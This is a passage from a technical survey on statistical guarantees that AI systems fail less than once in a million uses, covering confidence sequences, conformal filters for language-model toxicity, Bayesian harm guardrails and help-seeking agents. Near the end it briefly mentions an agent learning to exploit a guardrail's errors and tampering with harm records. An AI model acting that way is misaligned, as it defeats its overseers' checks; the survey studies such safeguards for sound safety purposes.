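In all these methods except the cumulant calculation, the evaluator makes the random draws under known rules and can make the initial draws independent. Any later dependence, as in splitting, comes from the procedure. But the methods also assume that the chosen distribution matches the one in actual use, and that assumption is doubtful.

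The choice of prompts can matter more than the choice of estimator. RARETRAP found that NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B gave an answer of at least 20,000 tokens to 54.5% of the prompts built from its own vocabulary, but to 0.9% of those built from another model's. Both figures can be accurate, since they describe different prompts. Eshra and colleagues present their estimates as a common basis for comparing models, and say that these estimates don't measure how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

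For sampled answers, the evaluator knows the distribution exactly because the model provides it. But the result applies to a single query, so the evaluator still has to decide which queries to include and how common each one is. The environment is even harder to handle, because reweighting an agent's run would require the probability of every tool response under both distributions, and nobody knows those probabilities for live systems. An evaluator could use a simulator instead, as deployment simulation does, but the estimate would describe the simulated environment.

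Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a distribution broad enough to give some probability to every input that might arise in use. If some inputs could be up to a million times more common in use than under that distribution, then by the likelihood-ratio bound, showing that the failure rate in use is at most one in a million requires estimating a rate as low as one in a trillion under the broad distribution. The rarest events in these language-model studies had probabilities of about one in a billion, a thousand times higher.

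## What can be guaranteed without i.i.d. samples?

Several theorems hold for samples that depend on each other or come from changing distributions. They give limited guarantees, such as a bound on the risk during the test or on an average over many cases, and they often need millions of observations. None shows that a system will fail less than once in a million uses from now on.

### A rule of three for dependent tests

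Let pₜ be the chance that test t fails, given everything that happened before it. The rule of three holds for the average of these chances, even if they differ from test to test and depend on earlier results.

To prove it, keep a running score that starts at 1. After a pass, multiply the score by e^(pₜ). After a failure, set it to zero for good. Given the past, the expected multiplier is (1 − pₜ)e^(pₜ), which is never more than 1, so the expected score never exceeds 1. By *Markov's inequality*, a quantity that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 has at most a 1/20 chance of being 20 or more. If every test passes, the score is e raised to the sum of the pₜ, which reaches 20 when the sum reaches ln 20, or about 3. Therefore

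$$P\left(\text{no failures in } n \text{ tests and } \sum_{t=1}^{n} p_t \ge \ln 20\right) \le \frac{1}{20}.$$

After 3 million tests with no failures, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the average of pₜ over those tests was below one in a million. I.i.d. samples would require the same number of tests, but this guarantee holds even if the distribution drifts and a tester chooses each prompt based on earlier answers.

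This is consistent with the finding that correlated tests can provide very little evidence, because pₜ measures conditional risk, which can differ from the long-run failure rate. In the earlier Klotz example, with a long-run failure rate of one in 1,000 and a repeat probability of 0.9, a test that follows a pass fails only about once in 10,000 times. Over a clean run of 10,000 tests, the pₜ therefore sum to about 1, well below 3, which is why such runs are common. The evaluator's bound of three in 10,000 is correct for the average conditional risk during the run, but too low for the long-run rate.

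The same reasoning applies to the earlier example of 50 prompts with 20 rewordings each. If all the rewordings of a prompt share one outcome and the first passes, the other 19 can't fail, so their pₜ is zero. The sum over 1,000 clean tests is then 50p instead of 1,000p, which gives the same 6% upper bound on p as before.

The bound covers only the tests that took place. If a fault becomes active on 1 January, pₜ for that fault is zero in every December test, so the December results give no information about it. To forecast later risk, the evaluator has to assume that it will be similar to the average risk so far, which is a weaker assumption than a fixed distribution.

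### Checking the record continuously

The running score is a *supermartingale*, a sequence whose expected next value, given the past, is never above its present one. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) reviews the main tool for such sequences, an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. Ville's inequality extends Markov's inequality from a single time to all times. If a non-negative supermartingale starts at 1, the chance that it *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The evaluator can therefore check the results after every test and stop as soon as the run without failures is long enough, without weakening the bound.

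This simple score is useless after a failure, because it stays at zero. A gentler score multiplies by e^(pₜ/2) after a pass and by half that after a failure. Its expected multiplier is also at most 1, and after k failures it gives the bound

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} p_t < 2(\ln 20 + k \ln 2) \approx 6.0 + 1.4k,$$

which holds at every n simultaneously with 95% confidence. The table compares this with the exact binomial bound for independent tests:

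| Failures so far | Tests for a bound of one in a million, fixed plan | Tests for the same bound on average conditional risk, stopping at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 6.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 7.4 million |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 8.8 million |
| 10 | 17.0 million | 19.9 million |

Bounds of this kind form a *confidence sequence*. *Time-uniform confidence bands for the CDF under nonstationarity* (2023) defines one as a series of confidence sets that, with a stated probability, contain the true value at every time, even if that value changes. Confidence sequences also exist for graded outcomes. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) requires only that the values lie between 0 and 1 and that their expected value, given the past, stays constant. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) removes the requirement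 of a constant expected value and bounds the running average of the conditional expected values. Its method could therefore track the average severity of an assistant's answers while its users change.

A running average reacts slowly, however. Suppose an assistant fails once in 10 million requests, and after 3 million requests an update makes failures 100 times more common. After another 30,000 requests, the average conditional risk is only two in 10 million, but the current risk is one in 100,000. There is a 74% chance that the update hasn't caused a failure yet. The developer can start a new sequence at each update, but must then collect millions of requests without a failure again before claiming that the risk is below one in a million.

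### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* gives a guarantee about the next case rather than the past ones. It assumes exchangeability, the condition in de Finetti's theorem, so the cases can depend on each other as long as reordering them doesn't change their joint probability.

Suppose an evaluator has severity scores for 999 answers, and one more answer comes from the same exchangeable source. Its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so the chance that it is the highest is one in 1,000, or less if there are ties. For a chosen miss rate α and n calibration scores, the method sets a threshold at the score with rank

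$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

counting from the smallest. The next score exceeds this threshold with probability at most α. In the usual application, the score measures how badly a possible answer fits the question, and the method reports every answer whose score is below the threshold. The reported set then contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − α.

When α is one in a million, k exceeds n unless there are at least 999,999 calibration cases. With fewer, the threshold is infinite and the guarantee is trivial. This minimum is lower than the three million cases that the rule of three requires, because the conformal guarantee is an average over all the calibration samples the evaluator might have drawn. If scores are independent and have no ties, then in 37% of samples of 999,999 cases, the true chance that a new score exceeds the highest one is above one in a million.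 An evaluator who wants 95% confidence that this chance is no more than one in a million for the sample they drew needs three million cases.

Exchangeability also limits the chance that n tests all pass and the next use fails to at most 1/(n + 1), because a lone failure is equally likely to be in any of the n + 1 positions. The chance of failure once the tests have passed can be higher than this limit. A system that fails independently once in 100,000 uses rarely passes a million tests, but when it does, its next use still has a one-in-100,000 chance of failing.

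### Why average coverage can miss what matters

Suppose a conformal filter guarantees that at most one answer in 1,000 exceeds its severity threshold. If one request in 2,000 asks about drug doses for infants, the guarantee could hold even if every answer to those requests exceeded the threshold, as long as fewer than one in 2,000 of the other answers did.

The developer can protect this group by calibrating on it alone. Guaranteeing a miss rate of one in 1,000 within the group takes at least 999 cases from it, and finding that many takes roughly 2 million ordinary requests. A rate of one in a million would take 2 billion. The developer also has to know which groups need protection, so this doesn't help with a kind of request that nobody has thought of.

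The guarantee also doesn't rule out a catastrophe. Like p, a miss rate doesn't measure severity, and even the first miss could cause irreparable harm.

### Conformal methods for changing data

Exchangeability fails when the deployment distribution differs from the calibration distribution. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) handles a known shift by weighting each calibration score by its likelihood ratio, as in the weighted tests discussed earlier. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the weights restore the guarantee if the ratio is known and the probabilities of the outcomes given each input stay the same. However, weighting reduces the effective sample size, so coverage varies more from one calibration sample to another, as *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) points out.

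*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one group of inputs is about 21 times more common in use than in the calibration data, while all others are about 1% less common. These ratios correspond to a group that grows from roughly 0.05% of cases to 1%. Weighting by them reduces the effective sample size by only about a sixth under the usual formula, but any bound scaled by the largest ratio in effect divides the size of the calibration set by 21.

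For a rare failure, the pessimistic figure can be the relevant one, because all the failures may be in that group. The weighted threshold also depends on the new input's weight. If α is one in a million, getting a finite threshold for an input from that group requires about 21 million calibration cases.

*Adaptive conformal inference*, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès published in 2021, needs no likelihood ratio and works for any sequence of data, even one that an adversary chooses. It adjusts the allowed miss rate aₜ after every case:

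$$a_{t+1} = a_t + \gamma(\alpha - m_t),$$

where mₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. A miss makes the method more cautious, and a long run without misses makes it less so. Since aₜ can't drift far outside the range from 0 to 1, the share of misses over T cases differs from α by at most about 1/(γT).

With a target miss rate of one in a million and a step size of 0.05, one miss lowers aₜ by 0.05 and each later success raises it by only 0.00000005. Recovery takes about a million cases, and until then aₜ is negative and the method has to cover every possibility. A filter run this way would block every answer for about a million requests. The long-run miss rate still meets the target, but the method becomes cautious only after the failure it was meant to prevent. It also works only if someone notices each miss and a safe fallback exists.

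### Controlling the worst answers of a language model

Recent work extends conformal methods from miss rates to severe losses, usually measured by *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR). CVaR is the average loss over the worst share of outcomes, which is the worst 10% at level β = 0.9.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, use an inexpensive automatic score to filter a model's answers. They use prompts with human ratings to calculate how strict the filter must be to keep the CVaR of the human ratings below a target with 95% confidence. If the automatic score disagrees badly with the human ratings, the filter can still meet the target, but it has to reject more answers.

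The experiment used 10,000 prompts and 40 answers per prompt from Llama 2 7B. An existing toxicity classifier replaced the human raters, and a deliberately biased version of it provided the automatic score. The experiment used 60% of the prompts to set the filter and the rest to test it. All three variants of the method kept the CVaR below the target at levels of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The variant that rejected the fewest answers has a guarantee only in the limit of many prompts, while the other two have guarantees at any sample size but were stricter than necessary.

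These guarantees require i.i.d. prompts and may fail if the prompts change. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) also controls CVaR and lists a similar limitation. Its guarantee requires losses that are exchangeable and that move in one direction as the filter tightens.

Even with i.i.d. prompts, the experiment provides little evidence about a catastrophe with a one-in-a-million chance per prompt. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, such an event adds at most 0.00001 to the CVaR at level 0.9, while the targets were between 0.15 and 0.35. It also has only a 0.6% chance of appearing among the 6,000 prompts used to set the filter.

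A later method, from Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, drops the i.i.d. assumption. It adjusts the filter after every answer, much as adaptive conformal inference does. Adaptive conformal inference can't control CVaR, because CVaR isn't a simple average of the losses in each round, so the new method also keeps a running estimate of where the worst share of losses begins. For any sequence of bounded losses, the CVaR of the losses that occurred over T rounds exceeds the target by at most a constant divided by √T.

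The test used Llama 3.2-3B with a CVaR target of 0.1. In some runs, the toxicity of the answers given to the filter rose steadily or jumped unpredictably. The CVaR at level 0.85 stayed close to the target, while a fixed filter set on the first 1,000 samples was much stricter than necessary.

The constant in the guarantee grows very quickly as the level approaches 1. At level 0.9, the guaranteed excess falls to 0.1 after roughly 100,000 rounds. Controlling the worst one in a million answers requires a level of 0.999999, where the bound stays above 1, the highest possible loss, for about 6 × 10²² rounds. At its mid-2025 volume, ChatGPT would take tens of billions of years to handle that many messages.

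### The worst case over nearby distributions

An evaluator who expects a small but unknown shift can take the worst case over every distribution close to the test distribution. The result is a *distributionally robust* bound. The total variation bound is one example, and another common choice limits the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

$$D(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_x Q(x)\ln\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)},$$

where P is the test distribution and Q the deployment distribution. The worst Q within a radius r makes all failing inputs more common by one factor and all other inputs less common by another. If the failure probability is p under P, its highest value q solves

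$$q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} = r.$$

The table shows q for a common failure and a rare one:

| Radius r | Worst case if p is 10% | Worst case if p is one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 10.04% | 2.7 in a million |
| 0.0001 | 10.4% | 38 in a million |
| 0.01 | 14.5% | 1,600 in a million |
| 0.1 | 26% | 12,000 in a million |

A radius of 0.01 is small, about the divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads 57% of the time. A shift of that size can change a 10% failure rate only moderately, but it can raise a one-in-a-million rate about 1,600-fold. The divergence averages the log likelihood ratio over all inputs, so a huge ratio on very rare inputs hardly affects it.

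This is still better than the total variation bound, which allows a failure rate of up to about 7% for the same radius. To keep a one-in-a-million failure rate from more than doubling, the radius must be below about 4 in 10 million. As with any maximum shift, the evaluator has to assume the radius.

*Huber-Robust Confidence Sequences* (2023) combines this approach with continuous monitoring. Its sequences remain valid even if each observation comes from its own distribution, which can depend on past observations, as long as that distribution is within a total variation distance ε of P. But more data can't remove the uncertainty that ε creates. If ε is 0.001 and the failure probability under P is one in 1,000, the data could contain no failures however many samples we collect.

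### Imitating a careful demonstrator

The guarantees so far concern frequencies, and a learning agent can satisfy many of them while still making one irreparable mistake. Some theorems instead limit the chance of a disaster over an agent's whole lifetime, in an environment that never resets. They replace the i.i.d. assumption with assumptions about the agent's hypotheses or the help it can get.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) studies an agent that learns to imitate a human demonstrator. The agent starts with a countable list of possible demonstrator policies and a prior weight for each, and updates the weights whenever the demonstrator acts. At each step, it shortlists every policy whose weight is at least a fraction c of the combined weight of all policies with equal or greater weight. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any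 shortlisted policy gives that action. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks the demonstrator to choose.

The main assumption is that the demonstrator's true policy is on the original list, with some prior weight w. Cohen and colleagues then prove that the true policy stays on the shortlist forever with probability at least 1 − c/w. They also show that the agent asks less and less often. If θₜ is the chance of asking at step t and there are A possible actions, then

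$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\right] \le s, \qquad s = \frac{A}{c^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

As long as the true policy stays on the shortlist, the agent's behaviour converges to the demonstrator's. The final theorem concerns dangerous events. If an event within the first t steps would have a very small probability P with the demonstrator in control, the chance that it happens with the agent in control, while the true policy stays on the shortlist, is at most about

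$$\frac{t^2 s}{(\ln(1/P))^3}.$$

This theorem also requires the environment to respond to an action in the same way regardless of who chose it. Unlike earlier theory that assumes bounded losses, it sets no limit on how bad the event can be.

The constants make the theorem useless for a one-in-a-million claim. c has to be a millionth of w to keep the chance of losing the true policy at one in a million. s is then about 7 × 10¹⁹, even if the agent has only two actions and starts almost certain of the right policy. Over a million steps, the bound falls below 1 only if P is smaller than about e^(−40 billion).

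A cruder argument gives a tighter bound over a few steps. While the true policy is on the shortlist, the agent's own chance of taking an action is never higher than the demonstrator's, and asking the demonstrator adds at most the same chance again. Each step therefore at most doubles an event's probability relative to the demonstrator. Over ten steps, an event with a one-in-a-billion chance under the demonstrator has at most about a one-in-a-million chance under the agent.

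The method also did much better in a toy simulation than the theorem guarantees. An agent with about half a million candidate policies made restaurant recommendations for three demanding clients of a travel agency. Over 20 runs, it asked for help about 487 times per run, out of roughly 12,300 recommendations, and no client quit.

Cohen and colleagues consider the assumption about the true policy unrealistic in many settings, because any computer model of a person will be somewhat wrong. Choosing c also requires an estimate of w, and they can offer no general guidance on estimating it.

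### Bounding harm with the most cautious plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies similar reasoning to a guardrail that checks each proposed action. The guardrail has a countable set of theories about the world, each of which gives a probability that the action causes harm. Nobody knows which theory is right, so the guardrail uses a pessimistic one that still fits the data.

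For i.i.d. data, Bengio and colleagues assume that the true theory has a positive prior probability and that no two theories make identical predictions. They prove that, after some finite number of observations, the true probability of harm never exceeds the probability given by a cautious theory, the one with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. The theorem does not specify how many observations this takes.

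Without i.i.d. data, the posterior may never settle on the true theory. But one divided by the true theory's posterior probability is a supermartingale, so Ville's inequality applies again. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior w. This gives two bounds that both hold at all times with that probability.

The weaker bound multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm it predicts, takes the largest product, and divides it by δw. If w is one in 1,000 and δ is 5%, this division multiplies the product by 20,000, so the bound is often above 1. The stronger bound uses the same kind of shortlist as the imitation agent. If the cut-off c is below δw, the true probability of harm is at most the highest probability given by any theory on the shortlist.

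An action can be approved at a risk of one in a million only if every theory on the shortlist puts the risk that low. Suppose a rival theory starts with the same weight as the truth and differs only in predicting harm one time in a million, while the truth predicts none. With c at 5 in 100,000, removing the rival from the shortlist takes about 10 million harmless observations, compared with three million under the rule of three. The Bayesian method has an advantage only when a dangerous theory also makes wrong predictions about common events, because ordinary data can then eliminate it quickly. The guarantee can also fail with probability δ, so keeping the overall risk near one in a million requires a δ that small too, which puts even more theories on the shortlist.

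Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a game with ten actions, in which a reward above a certain level made the machine explode and killed the agent. With a low cut-off, the guardrails rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With a cut-off close to 1, they rarely rejected anything and the agent died often. At intermediate cut-offs, the guardrails performed about as well as averaging the harm predictions over all theories.

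Nobody can yet compute the required posterior for a realistic set of theories, or search those theories for the most cautious one during use. A neural network could approximate both steps, but the agent might then learn to propose actions that exploit the network's errors. The data also can't separate the theory "harm occurred" from the theory "the system recorded harm", because the two make the same predictions as long as the records are right. With a low enough cut-off, both theories probably stay on the shortlist, and the guardrail could at least try to prevent the first act of tampering with the records.

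### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

An agent without a prior over theories needs another source of knowledge about actions it has never tried. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) give the agent a mentor. At each step the agent sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor what to do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these chances is the probability of surviving all T steps. *Regret* is the mentor's survival probability minus the agent's.

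They assume *local generalisation*, meaning that if the agent uses the mentor's advice for a different input, the added risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the two inputs. Their first theorem shows that, even with this assumption, the agent's worst-case regret approaches 1 if the share of steps on which it asks for advice shrinks to zero as T grows. In that worst case, the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe. This is true even for i.i.d. inputs that the agent knows in advance, so i.i.d. sampling isn't enough to make the problem solvable.

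For example, suppose the numbers from 0 to 1 are divided into 10,000 sections, and a coin toss decides which of two actions is safe in each. If L is 1, a wrong action carries an average risk of one in 40,000. An agent that has asked about only a few sections guesses wrong half the time in the others. Over a million steps, it makes about 500,000 wrong choices and has roughly a four-in-a-million chance of surviving.

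The positive theorem adds a limit on how complicated the mentor's policy can be. The agent has to know a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and the class has to be simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting without catastrophes. One version also requires that no set of inputs is too much more likely than under a uniform distribution, and the other allows arbitrary inputs but needs a simpler class. The agent follows what it has learned on familiar inputs and asks when an input is too far from those it has asked about. For inputs with n dimensions, its regret shrinks in proportion to

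$$T^{-1/(2n+1)}\log T,$$

and the share of steps on which it asks also goes to zero.

These rates are very slow. Ignoring constants, an agent with one-dimensional inputs needs about 10²³ steps to bring the guaranteed regret down to one in a million. With ten dimensions, it needs more than 10¹²⁶ steps, and the guaranteed share of questions takes 10⁴² steps to fall by a factor of ten.

In a follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) reduce that last figure to about 10²² and allow the agent's actions to change its later situations permanently. In their example, an agent must choose between two untried actions, one leading to heaven and the other to hell, and can learn which is which only by trying one or asking. Under assumptions similar to before, they prove that the average reward of an agent with a mentor approaches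 the mentor's, while the agent asks for help less and less often. They think theirs may be the first formal proof that an agent can do this in an unknown, unbounded environment with no resets.

The agent also has to see everything relevant about its situation and have a perfect measure of how unfamiliar each input is. Detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably remains an open problem. The theorems compare the agent with its mentor, so they guarantee safety only if the mentor is safe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no safe mentor exists for an application, it may be better to avoid that application.

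### Assumptions, guarantees and gaps

| Approach | Main assumptions | Guarantee | What remains for a one-in-a-million failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martingale rule of three | The grader catches every failure | After n clean tests, average conditional risk was below 3/n, with 95% confidence | Later steps can have any risk |
| Confidence sequence | Outcomes lie between known limits | A bound on average conditional risk that holds at every moment | Recent changes disappear in the average |
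| Conformal prediction | Exchangeable cases | The next case exceeds the threshold with at most the chosen probability | At least 999,999 calibration cases, and no protection for rare groups |
| Weighted conformal prediction | Known likelihood ratio; outcomes for a given input don't change | The same guarantee after a shift | Nobody knows the ratio for unseen inputs |
| Adaptive conformal inference | Someone notices every miss; a safe fallback exists | The long-run share of misses approaches the target for any data | The method reacts only after a miss |
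| Tail-risk control | Bounded losses, with either i.i.d. prompts or feedback after every answer | The average of the worst losses stays near or below a target | Experiments cover the worst 10% or more of answers |
| Distributionally robust bound | Deployment stays within a stated distance of the test distribution | A worst-case failure probability | A divergence of 0.01 allows 1.6 failures in 1,000 |
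| Conservative imitation | The demonstrator's policy is on the agent's list; help is always available | Very unlikely events stay unlikely, and questions become rarer | The constants are far too large |
| Bayesian harm bound | The true theory has a positive prior probability | With probability at least 1 − δ, true harm is at most the worst plausible prediction | Over-caution, and posteriors nobody can compute |
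| Asking for help | A safe mentor from a known, learnable class; local generalisation; perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs | The agent becomes almost as safe as the mentor and asks less often | Astronomically many steps, and any risk the mentor carries |
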